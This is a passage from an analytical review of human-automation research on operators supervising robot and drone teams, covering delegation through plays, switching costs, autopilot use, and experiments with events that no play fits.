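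This assumes that an operator who stops to think always recognises a misfit. An operator who catches only half of them saves half as much, so misfits must be twice as common before stopping to think is worthwhile. Some operators will also mistake a suitable play for a misfit and steer by hand when the play would have worked. Good judgement about plays therefore lowers the break-even point, even if it doesn't speed up the choice.

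The operator spends *c* on every order but gains *L* only on the rare occasions when the play would have failed. A designer can change this by letting the play start immediately and giving the operator an easy way to take over if it goes wrong. The operator then deliberates only about plays that are visibly failing, but by then some of *L* is lost, perhaps all of it if the robot has just run into two defenders. Such an override works best where failures develop slowly and the operator is watching.

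### One extra second with four vehicles and with eight

An extra second spent choosing a command delays an operator who has nothing else to do by only a second. When the operator controls several vehicles, time spent on one also keeps the others waiting.

Suppose each vehicle needs a command every 40 seconds, and each command takes four seconds to choose and give. The share of time for which the operator is busy is

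number of vehicles × time per command ÷ 40.

The operator is busy 40% of the time with four vehicles and 80% with eight. If a richer interface lengthens each command from four seconds to five, those shares rise to 50% and 100%. With eight vehicles, the operator then has no time left to look around, and any further delay puts the vehicles permanently behind. These figures are also invented, but they reproduce the pattern in the eight-interface experiment even though the time per choice is the same for both team sizes. Squire and Parasuraman's 2010 finding that the switch cost stays the same as the team grows is therefore compatible with an advantage that disappears in the larger team.

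Chen and colleagues describe a related model by Crandall and others (2005), which predicts how many robots one person can supervise. It compares the time a robot takes up with the time an operator can leave it alone, called its neglect tolerance. In the example here, increasing the time per command from four seconds to five lowers the maximum from ten vehicles to eight.

Things get bad well before the ceiling if the vehicles need attention at irregular moments. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and the time per command also varies at random, the average wait is

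time per command × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share).

With four vehicles, each would wait an average of 2.7 seconds for the operator if a command took four seconds, and five seconds if it took five. With eight vehicles, the average wait would be 16 seconds at four seconds per command, and at five the formula gives no finite wait. Real queues would be shorter, because a vehicle that is already waiting does not join the queue a second time.

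The waiting also changes the break-even point. With four vehicles, the extra second of choosing lengthens the time from request to completed command by 3.3 seconds, from 6.7 to 10. If a misfit still loses twelve seconds, choosing now saves time only when the play misfits at least 28% of the time, compared with 8% for a single vehicle. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of choosing, because a misfit that the operator has to repair also delays the other vehicles. How much it understates the benefit depends on how much of the lost time is the operator's and how much is only the robot's.

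A command that takes longer to choose can still use less of the operator's time overall if it keeps the robot busy for long enough. If every second of the 2006 switch times counts as work, a waypoint that takes 2.47 seconds and occupies a robot for 10 seconds uses 25% of the operator's time, while a play that takes 6.55 seconds and runs for 40 uses 16%. The play has to last about 2.7 times as long as the waypoint to use the same share of the operator's time. A patrol could easily last that long, but a rush at the flag might not.

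A system can turn automation on and off itself, which spares the operator the decision. *Adaptive Automation As A Task Switching And Task Congruence Challenge* (Reinerman-Jones, Taylor and colleagues, 2011) found that this switching harmed performance when the task was demanding and improved it when demand was low. Since the operator did not decide when to switch, decision overhead in the strict sense cannot explain the harm. Adjusting to a new division of labour apparently takes effort whoever orders the change, and the harm comes when demand is high, which is when an adaptive system would be expected to step in. The same experiment found that more automation helped at every level of demand, which is an argument for leaving it on through a busy spell.

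### Staying with the current task

The break-even rule describes when an operator should switch. Switch times don't show whether people follow the rule, because they exist only for the switches people made. If RoboFlag players avoided the changes that would have taken the most thought, the 4.59-second average does not include those changes.

There is good evidence that people avoid switching tasks in general. Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, combined 31 experiments on how people choose between tasks that they cannot do at the same time. Across 25 estimates, people stayed with their current task about 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 58 to 62%). In many of these experiments, people were told to do both tasks equally often and in random order, which would mean staying 50% of the time. When two tasks differed in difficulty, people chose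 the easier one 63% of the time. The researchers attribute the reluctance to switch to the mental effort it takes.

They turned these tendencies into a model of an overloaded operator. At each step, the operator either continues the current task or switches to a waiting one. The operator is more likely to switch to a task that is easy, interesting, important or hard to overlook. In one set of experiments with four tasks, participants favored a conspicuous, easy task over others rated more interesting and more important.

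If the same is true of people managing a team of drones, an operator who is steering one drone by hand would tend to keep steering it, and might turn next to the drone with the flashing icon instead of the one in real trouble. An operator who has called a play would tend to let it run even after taking over would be better. People with a flexible interface would then use the flexibility less than they should, and experiments would underestimate how much it could help someone who judged better when to switch.

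But the evidence comes from switching between separate tasks, most of them simple and about a second long, whereas changing from a play to waypoints is a change of method within one task. Wickens and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the experiments did not really overload anyone. Their model is a reasonable source of predictions about drone operators, but the 60% is not a measurement of them.

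### An autopilot that nobody used as intended

Reluctance to switch is sometimes justified. Kirlik (1993), in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, argued that the work of programming, engaging and disengaging an automated aid can outweigh its benefit, in which case a well-adapted operator will not use it. The argument rests on a helicopter simulation that Kirlik (1991) had described at length in a NASA report.

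One person flew a scout helicopter over a partly wooded area for half an hour, looking for cargo and enemy craft, while commanding four other helicopters by typing orders. The scout coasted to a stop if the pilot let go of the controls to type. An autopilot could fly it to a point on the map, but only at 75% of its top speed, and it used more fuel. The experimenters thought it was obviously sensible to fly by hand, engage the autopilot before typing, and take over again afterwards.

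Five people did the job alone, and none of them used this strategy. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, and one hardly used it. The other two switched it on and off, but they were no more likely to have it on while typing than at other times.

The timing helps explain their behaviour. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds, while a typing session lasted 5 to 15, so a pilot could easily spend eight seconds engaging the autopilot to control the scout for ten. Some messages were also emergencies, in which every second of delay raised the chance of losing one of the other helicopters.

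To find the best strategy, Kirlik used a Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves between a few states and what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. There were four states, since the scout was under manual or automatic control and typing was or was not necessary. Choosing manual or automatic control in each state gives 16 strategies. The scout's flight scored one unit per second with the autopilot flying, *M* units with a human flying, and nothing when neither was flying it. Typing sessions lasted 10 seconds on average and came 40 seconds apart, and disengaging the autopilot took one second. Kirlik then varied *M*, the time *E* needed to engage the autopilot, and the penalty *P* for each second a message was late.

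The main results are easy to work out by hand. A pilot who always uses the autopilot earns 1 unit per second. One who always flies manually earns *M* for 40 seconds out of every 50, or 0.8*M*. With the strategy that the experimenters expected, one full cycle takes 40 + *E* + 10 + 1 seconds, and the average earnings are

(40*M* + 10 − *P* × *E*) ÷ (51 + *E*).

For a pilot who flies 40% better than the autopilot (*M* = 1.4), this gives the following earnings per second:

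| Strategy | *E* = 1 s, no penalty | *E* = 8 s, no penalty | *E* = 1 s, *P* = 5 | *E* = 8 s, *P* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always autopilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always manual | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Autopilot only while typing | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.44 |

The real autopilot took roughly eight seconds to engage. With that delay, the expected strategy gains nothing over flying by hand, even if the messages can wait. If the penalty for each second of delay is five times what the autopilot gains in a second, the expected strategy is by far the worst of the three. In that case, pilots do best to stay with one form of control. Manual control is better for anyone who flies more than 25% better than the autopilot, and the autopilot is better for everyone else. This could explain why three people used one form of control almost exclusively.

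Kirlik's model does not prove that the pilots reasoned their way to their strategies. Kirlik built it after seeing what the five pilots did, could not measure the penalty for late messages, and did not offer it as an account of how people arrive at a strategy. The two pilots who alternated may have done so because the map cursor was too coarse to set the scout down precisely at a piece of cargo, so they sometimes had to fly by hand. The model does show that an experimenter who sees people ignoring an aid cannot conclude from this that they are using it badly.

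Other researchers have seen the same reluctance. Kirlik cites Berg and Sheridan (1985), whose subjects avoided an autopilot in a flight simulation because engaging it took more time and effort than it was worth. Chen and colleagues describe a 2004 simulation with two or four drones in which people hardly used the automated help. They used it somewhat more when time was short, but still rarely.

Most of Kirlik's eight seconds were spent giving a command rather than choosing one, so they are not decision overhead. But the operator's total delay includes both, and in a ten-second emergency it makes no difference how eight seconds are split between choosing a play and setting it up. Better menus and shortcuts can reduce the setup time, whereas the time spent choosing depends more on how well the operator knows the plays. In the helicopter task, with *M* = 1.4 and the penalty at five, the designers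 would have had to cut the engagement time from eight seconds to less than one and a half before the strategy they had planned for became the best one.

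## Drone simulations comparing whole tasks with low-level control

RoboFlag players only had to move robots around a field. Drone operators also aim cameras, identify what they see, prepare weapons and answer messages, and a play can take over some of that work along with the flying. In 2009, Lisa Fern and Robert Shively compared several levels of automation in MUSIM, the US Army's simulator of a ground station for multiple drones. Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, cite this as one of three experiments in which Playbook improved performance and workload compared with manual control or with automation for single drones. They cover all three in one sentence without figures, so their summary supports only the direction of the effect. It also does not show whether plays helped because they automated more of the work or because one command could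 address several drones.

### Two people sharing a pool of drones

Fern and colleagues had two operators share three or five drones, so that whoever had the more urgent job could borrow one from the other. Their full report came out in March 2018 but gives no date for the experiment. The experiment is probably several years older, because the same seven researchers published a paper on shared control in 2011 and the simulator ran on a graphics card first sold in 2006.

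Six pairs of friends or co-workers took part, all men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had no military or flying experience. In each eight-minute mission, one partner watched the exit of a city building and the other a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles with a camera and track military ones. If a gun appeared on a military vehicle, they had to confirm it with a second drone's camera and then fire. They also answered chat messages about the mission.

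Every pair worked in three modes. In the manual mode, participants set waypoints and aimed each camera themselves. The "Tools" mode added three camera aids, which showed where each drone's camera was pointing, adjusted the zoom to keep the same patch of ground in view, and linked cameras so that they pointed at the same spot. The Playbook mode instead added three plays. "Surveillance" sent drones to watch chosen points, "Route Recon" had them fly along a road and film it, and "Prosecute Target" locked the cameras onto a vehicle and readied the laser and missile. Participants could pick the drones for a play or let the software pick them. They still had to aim a camera at each civilian car to mark it, so this mode resembled the RoboFlag condition with both plays and waypoints, and no mode offered plays alone.

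| Measure | Manual | Tools | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles correctly attacked | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles correctly marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Overall score, as a share of the maximum | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Overall scores did not differ significantly between Playbook and manual control, although the abstract reports better overall performance with Playbook. With Playbook, participants correctly marked significantly more civilian vehicles and, in the city, took about half as long to attack. They correctly tracked about 59% of military vehicles, with no significant difference between modes.

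The overall score understates the benefit of the plays because it ignores time. Correct answers earned 50 points for an armed vehicle, 20 for a tracked one, 5 for a civilian one and 10 for a chat message. A mission with three armed vehicles, seven military vehicles to track, thirty civilian ones and six messages was therefore worth at most 500 points, and attacking in 33 seconds instead of 65 added nothing to the score. However, there were only six pairs, and the researchers analysed the twelve participants as individuals although partners depended on each other for drones, so the experiment provides less independent evidence than twelve separate operators would have.

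The effect on the participants' effort is also unclear. They rated their workload about halfway up the scale in every mode, with no significant differences. Fern and colleagues argue that the better marking and faster replies with Playbook indicate spare capacity. But participants also answered fewer messages with Playbook than under manual control, which suggests the opposite. The researchers say this happened because the plays and tools drew attention to the camera images and away from the chat window.

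### How much of the benefit came from the plays

In the city, participants attacked as quickly with the camera tools as with the plays. Fern and colleagues think both the tools and the plays helped people point the second drone's camera at a vehicle among heavy traffic and tall buildings. On the open road, where vehicles were easier to find, attack times did not differ significantly between modes. Much of Playbook's time advantage may therefore have come from controlling two cameras together, which increases aggregation without increasing abstraction. The comparison is imperfect because the average attack time for the tools covers only the armed vehicles that participants managed to attack, about a third of the total.

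That low success rate is the more surprising result, since people with the tools could still do everything by hand. It is evidence that extra options can hurt. The tools were apparently easy to operate, as participants rated their ease of use 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the plays. Fern and colleagues suspect that participants had trouble working out when each tool would help. The purpose of "Prosecute Target" is obvious from its name, whereas linking two cameras could be useful in many situations or none. If so, deciding when to use a tool took more effort than deciding when to use a play, although nobody measured this. The report is inconsistent about how useful participants found the tools. In the results section, tools and plays have the same average usefulness rating, 6.75 out of 7, but according to the discussion, participants found the tools less useful and many felt that they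 made attacks harder.

More drones did not reduce Playbook's advantage. The overall score rose from 55% with three drones to 62% with five, and the researchers found no interaction between the number of drones and the mode. But in RoboFlag, the advantage of flexible interfaces disappeared when the team grew from four robots to eight. One likely reason is that RoboFlag's opposing team grew too, while the drone operators faced the same number of vehicles and messages with three drones as with five. The drone operators could also divide the work between two people.

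The plays fitted this mission unusually well because Fern and colleagues had written one for each main job. They warn that a small set of plays would help less in a mission whose tasks kept changing. Other experiments created this problem on purpose.

### Giving a task to the team or to one vehicle

Playbook's software took over several jobs at once, flying the drones, aiming their cameras, preparing weapons and sometimes choosing which drone to use. An experiment published in 2014 focused on the choice of vehicle. In one condition, a single operator assigned each task to a particular uncrewed vehicle. In the other, the operator listed the tasks and the vehicles divided them among themselves. In the depot example from the start of this report, the operator in the second condition would say "follow the truck" instead of "drone three, follow the truck".

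Operators who commanded by task performed significantly better overall, and their performance held up better as their workload increased. One reason may be that they had fewer decisions to make. When an operator only lists the tasks, the software chooses a vehicle for each one and decides whether to change it if a vehicle runs late or a new task arrives. An operator who assigns vehicles has to make both decisions. How often new plans arrive also matters, because every revision takes some of the operator's time.

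The result supports delegating vehicle allocation, but it does not show that operators should lose the ability to do it themselves, because both conditions fixed the method of command in advance. The researchers recommended work on a flexible system that would let operators concentrate on the main goal and still take lower-level control when necessary, without a loss of performance.

### Operators who invented their own team strategy

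Some operators think in terms of the whole team even when the interface accepts commands for only one robot at a time. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues found this in one of the four experiments with simulated robots in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (2007), which involved 80 people in all. They distinguish two styles of management. In the sequencing style, the operator instructs one robot and leaves it alone while attending to the next. In the playbook style, the operator gives a high-level order to a group of robots and watches for failures.

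In the experiment, 23 people guided three robots to goals that kept appearing at random places. Each robot either needed steering or could find its own way to a region the operator selected. The researchers had measured how a robot's progress depended on how long the operator attended to it and then left it alone. They used this to predict the whole team's performance, assuming that operators would take the robots in turn.

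The predictions were close in the simpler environments, but in the most complex one, people who had to steer two or three robots did better than predicted because they stopped attending to each robot in turn. Instead, they spread the robots out, guided whichever one was near a goal and ignored goals far from any robot. Goodrich and colleagues call this a "zone defense" and regard it as a simple form of playbook-style management.

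This makes manual control and plays harder to compare. Without plays, operators cannot order a team behaviour in one command, but they can still plan one and carry it out by hand. Good manual results may therefore reflect team-level planning as much as skill at steering. The experiment also qualifies the evidence that overloaded people tend to stick with what they are doing, since these operators abandoned an unworkable strategy. However, they changed their overall plan rather than the form of their commands.

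### What happens while the operator looks away

Delegation frees attention for other work, but the operator then has to notice when something goes wrong. In another of the four experiments, 16 people guided one robot through a maze while solving two-digit sums. They either steered it directly or set waypoints for it to follow. The robot sometimes got stuck, and without an alarm, people using waypoints left it standing significantly longer than those who steered it. Adding a beep and a flashing icon eliminated the difference. Some of the disadvantage of high-level control can therefore come from the lack of a suitable alert, which a designer can add without changing how much the operator delegates.

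Goodrich and colleagues then had 11 people use three robots to catch three opponents. Two robots had to get close to an opponent at the same time to catch it. A game of Tetris interrupted the participants at random, and they could not see or direct the robots while it lasted. The researchers compared five arrangements, starting with pure steering, then adding behaviours such as wandering or following an opponent, then letting the robots change behaviour by themselves in some situations. Two arrangements also had a command that moved the whole team to a new place.

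Very few participants used the team command when the robots stopped on arrival and waited. More used it when the robots went on to wander or follow opponents automatically. Compared with the best arrangement without a team command, the robots then made fewer contacts with opponents while the operator was attending to them, but many more while the operator was playing Tetris. The operators apparently spent more of their time planning, which led to more contacts while they played Tetris.

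The value of a team command thus depended on what the robots did after carrying it out. A command that leaves three robots standing still soon needs three more commands, so it reduces the operator's work only briefly. The evidence is limited, because the study had only eleven participants for five arrangements that differed in several ways, and Goodrich and colleagues report no statistical tests of these differences. They also note that team automation may change how operators spend their time without improving the team's performance.

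### More control over the paths, worse plans

The experiment closest to Playbook gives the clearest case of low-level control making results worse. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to cross dangerous ground and reach three places at the same time or in a set order. For each robot, the software worked out several possible paths, the arrival times each path allowed and a penalty that increased with exposure to danger. Participants had to find a plan that met the timing requirements with the lowest total penalty.

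They did this with four interfaces. One was a graph of cost against arrival time, another a simple choice of feasible arrival times, and a third a set of bars showing the cost to each robot and to the team. The fourth was a map on which participants could change one robot's path, and the software then adjusted the other two paths to keep the timing right.

Participants rated the map significantly harder to use, made more mouse clicks with it, and produced plans that were significantly more costly. Response times did not differ significantly in most conditions, but when some areas were off limits, people worked faster with the map, presumably because they could see at once which paths to avoid.

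The arrival-time interface probably led to lower-cost plans than the map because its software kept only the lowest-cost path for each arrival time. Suppose a robot can arrive after 60 seconds by a path that costs 10 or by one that costs 14. An operator who selects "60 seconds" gets the lower-cost path without having to know about it. An operator who works on the map may pick the higher-cost one because it looks more direct. The difficulty of seeing costs on the map is a less likely explanation, since the arrival-time interface did not show costs at all.

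Goodrich and colleagues concluded that operators of a coordinated team may do better to adjust cost and timing than to direct individual robots. This is a useful refinement of delegation because the operator still makes the important choice, such as how much risk to accept, but in terms the software can optimise. However, the result depends on the software having the right measure of cost. The experimenters judged plans by the same costs that the software minimised, so participants could not improve on its plans by using their own knowledge. A commander who knows that one robot is expendable might choose a plan with a higher total cost. To allow for such trade-offs, the researchers suggested making arrival times, costs and paths all available for the operator to use as the mission requires.

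### Surrounding a truck with four robots

The strongest results for a high fixed level of automation come from a simulated pursuit. Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011), in *RoboLeader*, tested a software agent that acted as an intermediary between the operator and four ground robots. The 28 participants had to use the robots to surround a truck moving through city streets while watching video from all four for armed insurgents. An uncrewed aircraft tracked the truck and updated its position on the map.

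Each participant completed four scenarios of about 20 minutes each. In the manual condition, they set the waypoints for every robot. In two semi-autonomous conditions, they chose each robot's destination and RoboLeader planned the route. One of these added bar graphs that showed how well the robots were closing in. In the "fully automated" condition, RoboLeader proposed both the destinations and the routes, and the participant could accept, change or reject them.

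| Condition | Participants who surrounded the truck |
|---|---|
| Manual | 63% |
| Semi-autonomous, no graphs | 96% |
| Semi-autonomous, with graphs | 86% |
| Fully automated | 86% |

Chen and colleagues' 89% success rate for assistance from RoboLeader is the average of the last three conditions. Assistance clearly helped, but full automation did not produce the most successes. The difference between 96% and 86% is only about three people, so it isn't good evidence that full automation was worse. Most of the improvement came when the software took over the routes, and letting it choose the destinations too did not raise the success rate further.

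Full automation did significantly better than all three other conditions on another measure, the encapsulation score. Chen and colleagues describe this score in terms of how many of the truck's escape routes had a robot assigned to them. RoboLeader calculated it with the same algorithm it used to plan the robots' movements, so the researchers were partly grading the software by its own standard. An operator who briefly left a route open for a good reason, such as bringing two robots around together, would still have lost points.

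Participants rated their workload slightly lower with assistance, at 58.4 on average compared with 63.9 under manual control, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the assisted conditions. Participants found between 61% and 64% of the insurgents in every condition, so any attention RoboLeader freed did not help them detect more. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with four or eight robots, RoboLeader shortened missions by about 13% but did not significantly improve target detection.

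### Why the pursuit suited fixed automation

A computer could do this task by calculation. RoboLeader identified the street intersections through which robots could approach the truck or block its escape, and worked out a path from every robot to every intersection. It sent the closest robot to its intersection, then the next closest, until it had assigned all four. Then it repeated the process with the truck's new position. With four intersections, each round required only 16 paths, but a person would have had to compare them by eye while watching four videos.

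The software also had nearly all the information it needed. The aircraft reported the truck's position and direction, and the map showed the hostile areas that the robots had to avoid. RoboFlag players, by contrast, had to guess the opponent's plan from partial sightings. If the truck had disappeared under a bridge, an operator might have been better at judging where it was likely to come out than a program designed for a continuous track.

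The truck's low speed helped as well. At about 3 miles per hour, it took more than a minute to travel 100 metres, so a plan stayed useful for some time and the software could easily keep up. Chen and colleagues think a faster truck would have made RoboLeader even more valuable, since the task would have been harder for people. That seems right as long as the software's plans are good, but the operator would also have less time to recognise and correct a bad one.

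Finally, the objective never changed. Nobody had to decide whether the truck was worth following or whether the robots should protect something else. In the depot example, "defend" is a risky command because the truck might be a decoy. RoboLeader's participants had no such doubt about their truck, so they lost little by letting the software choose destinations.

These features explain why a fixed high level of automation could work well, but the experiment does not show that it works better than a flexible interface, because no condition let participants move freely between manual, semi-autonomous and fully automated control. The fully automated condition also had an override, and Chen and colleagues do not report how often participants used it. The condition's success may therefore be partly due to operators who accepted most plans and corrected a few. If so, it combined good default behaviour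 with human intervention, which proponents of delegation also recommend.

### A more recent test with four drones

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) reports a simulation in which the drones flew themselves in every condition. The conditions differed in authority, the dimension that Furukawa's grid leaves out. The analysis included 41 people, each of whom supervised four drones in a series of five-minute missions. The drones photographed soldiers along several routes, and each soldier had to be classified as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant chose a route for a supply convoy.

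In the manual condition, participants classified the targets themselves. With "advice", a drone suggested a category, but the participant still had to select it. With "consent", the software selected the category in advance and the participant only had to confirm or change it. With "veto", the software classified and confirmed the target, and the participant could correct the classification afterwards. The software misclassified two of the 24 targets it found in each mission.

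Participants classified targets more accurately and reported less workload and stress with consent or veto than with manual control or advice. Advice brought no significant improvement over manual control on any of these measures. Several participants said that with advice they still had to look at the picture and choose the category. The camera tools in the MUSIM experiment had a similar drawback, because they gave operators more to work with but still left them to decide how to use it. In both simulations, people benefited more when the software completed a recognisable part of the job.

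The results for the choice of convoy route were slightly different. Of the 41 participants, four chose a wrong route in the manual condition, none with advice, one with consent and two with veto. These numbers are too small to rank the conditions, but they are a reason not to equate accurate classification with a good final decision. The researchers excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manually taken photographs were far from the average. These people might have relied on the software unusually heavily or hardly at all, so the results may apply less to operators who do either.

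The 2022 results agree with the earlier simulations that automation can reduce an operator's work and improve accuracy. The 2022 experiment did not test the 2014 finding that operators did better when they commanded by task, because nobody in it had to assign tasks to vehicles.

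## Experiments in which no available play suits the event

The drone operators in the MUSIM experiment had a play for each main job in their mission. Real missions can also include misfit events, which no available play handles well. An experiment without a misfit event can show only how useful plays are when their programmers have foreseen everything. RoboFlag, with its unpredictable opponents, only partly tested how useful plays are otherwise, because players had ready-made plays for both attack and defence.

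The proportion of misfit events can change the result of a test. If a play saves 20 seconds when it fits and loses 60 seconds when it doesn't (both figures are invented), the average saving is 20 seconds when it always fits, 12 seconds when one event in ten is a misfit, and zero when one in four is. An experimenter can make the same play look excellent or useless by choosing the events. Reporting the results for fitting and misfit events separately is fairer, because readers can then weight them by how often they expect misfits in their own missions.

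### Why writing more plays does not solve the problem

Miller (2014) explains in *Trust and Delegation* why plays will always leave gaps. Instructions that covered every contingency would amount to a computer program, and whoever wrote them would have to foresee every possible interaction and failure. Delegation saves effort because the supervisor leaves out most of this detail.

Human subordinates fill the gaps with goals and conventions they share with the supervisor. Miller calls this shared background a "backplane". His example is the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws the ball to one of them. The captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players. If the quarterback can't make the throw, he may run with the ball, because he knows the play is meant to gain ground.

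Software that runs "patrol border" contains no such knowledge unless somebody has programmed it in. If the truck breaks through the fence and heads for the fuel tanks, the drones may go on patrolling the fence. Some systems contain a little of this knowledge. A drone may return to a set point when it loses its control signal, or alert the operator when it reaches "bingo" fuel, the level at which it has to turn back. Miller proposes connecting such safeguards to the plays, so that the software would warn the operator before starting a play that would run a drone down to that level. This would catch plays that are unsuitable because of fuel, but it wouldn't detect that a truck was a decoy.

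### Missing plays and poorly fitting plays

The researchers who developed Playbook studied misfit events for the US Army and published a taxonomy of them in 2011. Its basic distinction is between situations where no play exists for what the operator needs and situations where the only available plays fit poorly.

Either kind of event could happen at the depot. If one drone crashes outside the fence and the operator wants another to guide a recovery crew to it, "follow", "patrol border" and "defend" are all useless. The operator will probably realise that no suitable play exists as soon as they look at the list. If the truck stops and its driver continues on foot, "follow" fits poorly because it keeps the drone over an empty truck.

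A play can also fit poorly in other ways. It may have the right goal but use the wrong method, as when "follow" flies a drone directly behind a truck that the operator wants to watch without being seen. Or it may suit the event but not the drone, which might have too little fuel for a long pursuit. These cases are harder to notice than a missing play because the drone does what the operator ordered and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

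Besides complacency and automation bias, the Playbook researchers worried that operators' expectations and loss of training might leave them badly prepared for such events. In the depot, an operator who had seen only trucks for a month might not expect a person on foot, and one who had called plays all month might have become slow at steering by hand.

### Faster responses from operators who had plays

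By 2011, the Playbook researchers had run three experiments on some of these conditions. An experiment that Shaw, Emfield and others published in 2010 is probably one of the three, because the 2011 publication cites it and Shaw, Emfield, Miller and Parasuraman worked on both. Counting the 2010 result as independent confirmation of the three experiments would therefore be a mistake.

In the 2010 experiment, participants supervised several simulated drones under two levels of task load, with access to different levels of automation. The highest-level plays improved performance under both loads. When an event occurred that the plays did not suit, participants with access to the highest-level plays responded fastest, provided they could revert to manual control.

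This result is encouraging for delegation because the opposite was plausible. Operators who had been calling plays might have been slower to notice something unusual, or might have lost time looking for a play to deal with it. Fern and colleagues count the 2010 experiment and the 2011 work among those that improved performance and workload, so the faster responses do not seem to have required more effort overall. However, workload over a whole mission is weak evidence of workload in the few moments after a surprise.

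An operator who has high-level plays and can also take manual control has a flexible interface, so the result does not support giving operators high-level plays alone. This agrees with the trouble RoboFlag operators had when they could use only plays. The two sets of results are not fully independent, however, because Parasuraman and Miller took part in both lines of research.

When no available play suits an event, handling it successfully matters at least as much as reacting quickly. An operator who sends a drone after the driver in four seconds has responded badly if the driver was only there to draw the drone away.

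### Spare attention, manual skill or recognition

Three things have to happen before an operator can deal with a misfit event. The operator has to notice it, recognise that no play fits, and carry out a response by hand. The total response time is the sum of the three:

response time = time to notice + time to recognise the misfit + time to act.

Plays could affect each part of the response time differently. Suppose operators with plays take 6 seconds to notice the event, 4 to recognise the misfit and 10 to steer, while operators without plays take 14, 2 and 8. Operators with plays would respond faster overall, in 20 seconds rather than 24, despite being slower to recognise the misfit and to steer. A fast total, as in the 2010 experiment, could therefore hide some loss of manual skill.

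The most natural explanation for the faster responses is that plays take over routine steering, so operators have more attention to spare for looking around and are less likely to be busy with another drone when the event occurs. If so, the advantage at the misfit event should grow with task load, because operators who steer by hand have the least attention to spare when the load is high. Plays improved performance at both levels of task load, which is compatible with this explanation but does not show that the advantage at the misfit event grew.

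Plays may also give operators time to watch for surprises without ensuring that they do so. An operator may instead spend the extra time answering messages, the kind of competing task that *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links to complacency. RoboLeader's help, for example, did not lead participants to find more insurgents.

Retained manual skill is a weaker explanation for the advantage. Operators who steered by hand throughout a mission presumably had more practice than those who called plays, so they should have responded fastest if skill had been the main factor. Operators still need that skill to revert to manual control. But a simulator session is a poor test of whether calling plays erodes it, because participants have usually just learned the controls, whereas an operator in service might call plays for months without steering by hand.

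The third explanation is that plays make misfits easier to recognise. Miller argues that giving an order sets the supervisor's expectations, so departures from them stand out. He compares the supervisor to an anaesthesiologist who reviews the plans of several subordinates at the start, hears periodic updates, and lets them interrupt other work if something departs significantly from the plan. Similarly, an operator who has ordered "follow" expects the drone to keep the truck in view, and should notice quickly if it loses the truck.

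This argument works for plays that fail to do what the operator ordered, but it is weaker when a play succeeds and the order no longer makes sense. If the driver leaves the truck, the drone keeps the truck in view as expected, so software that reports only departures from the plan reports nothing. The operator may even take longer to notice the problem than under manual control, where setting waypoints requires them to keep looking at the truck.

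The 2010 result fits spare attention best, but recognition may also have contributed. Researchers could separate the two by recording where operators look and when they first act, since operators with spare attention should look at the event sooner. They could also freeze the simulation during an event and ask which play, if any, would deal with it. If recognition explains the advantage, operators with plays should answer better even when the experimenter has pointed out the event to everyone.

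### Whether operators forced a poor play onto the event

The fast responses in the 2010 experiment suggest that operators did not spend long trying plays that did not work, though some may have tried one briefly. An operator could call an unsuitable play, see it fail and take over within a few seconds, and still respond sooner than someone who was busy steering when the event began.

The record of commands can help settle the question, but the first command after the event is not enough. Suppose the driver runs from the truck and the operator calls "follow" on the truck with two more drones. The operator could have missed that the target has changed, or could sensibly be using the play to bring two drones into the area quickly before steering them by hand. An operator who was using the play as a stopgap will take over when the drones arrive, while one who has misapplied it will leave it running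 or call it again.

Operators will probably sometimes force a play onto an event it doesn't suit, because people are generally reluctant to switch tasks and a play that does part of the job is more tempting than one that fails outright. In the depot, "patrol border" would keep a few cameras near the fence while the driver walked around inside it, so an operator could easily think the situation was under control.

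Operators can also modify a play instead of accepting it as it is or giving it up. Miller describes how a supervisor can add conditions to a play or use it as the starting point for a new one. A captain can call a Hail Mary and tell four players which patterns to run, or order the same play with a fake pass so that the quarterback can run. A drone operator might order "follow, but stay south of the road". This keeps most of the benefit of the play and corrects the part that does not fit.

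Miller notes that more detailed instructions take more time and effort, so adjusting a play is most promising when the operator notices that the play doesn't fit before calling it, or when the event develops slowly. In an emergency, the operator may do better to take over a drone.

General-purpose aids are another possible answer, since they do not require a programmer to have foreseen the event. Before the MUSIM experiment, Fern and colleagues expected the value of plays to depend on how well they suited each task, and expected the camera tools to help more generally. But the tools had poor results in that experiment, which is a reason not to rely on them in a surprise, when the operator has little time to work out how a tool could help.

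### What one surprise per person can measure

A good reason to surprise each participant only once is that a second surprise measures how people behave when they have been warned. Onnasch (2013), in discussing first failures, points out that people sometimes rely on automation too much because it has worked properly for a long time. After the first failure, they know another is possible and may check more often.

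Wickens and colleagues likewise studied the first error of a decision aid. They noted that previous comparisons of wrong and missing advice had not separated the kind of error from how much people expected it. An experiment on misfit events could have the same problem. If every participant faced a missing play first and a poorly fitting one second, they might respond better to the second event only because the first had put them on guard.

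The drawback is that each person provides a single observation. Suppose a researcher tests 12 people with plays and 12 without, and 8 of the first group miss the event compared with 4 of the second. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 22% of the time if plays made no difference. A group with no misses is not conclusive either, because if operators miss one such event in five, there is still a 7% chance that all 12 people will catch it.

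Reaction times contain more information than a count of misses, but people who never respond have no reaction time. If researchers leave them out of the average, a group in which five people respond quickly and seven miss the event will look faster than one in which all twelve respond a little later. Researchers should therefore report the number of people who missed the event alongside any average.

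Even a large experiment with one surprise per person could not show on its own that participants were complacent, because a person who checks sensibly can still miss the truck if they are looking at another drone when it appears. Researchers would also need to know how often participants looked at each drone before the event, and how often they should have looked given how reliable the plays were.

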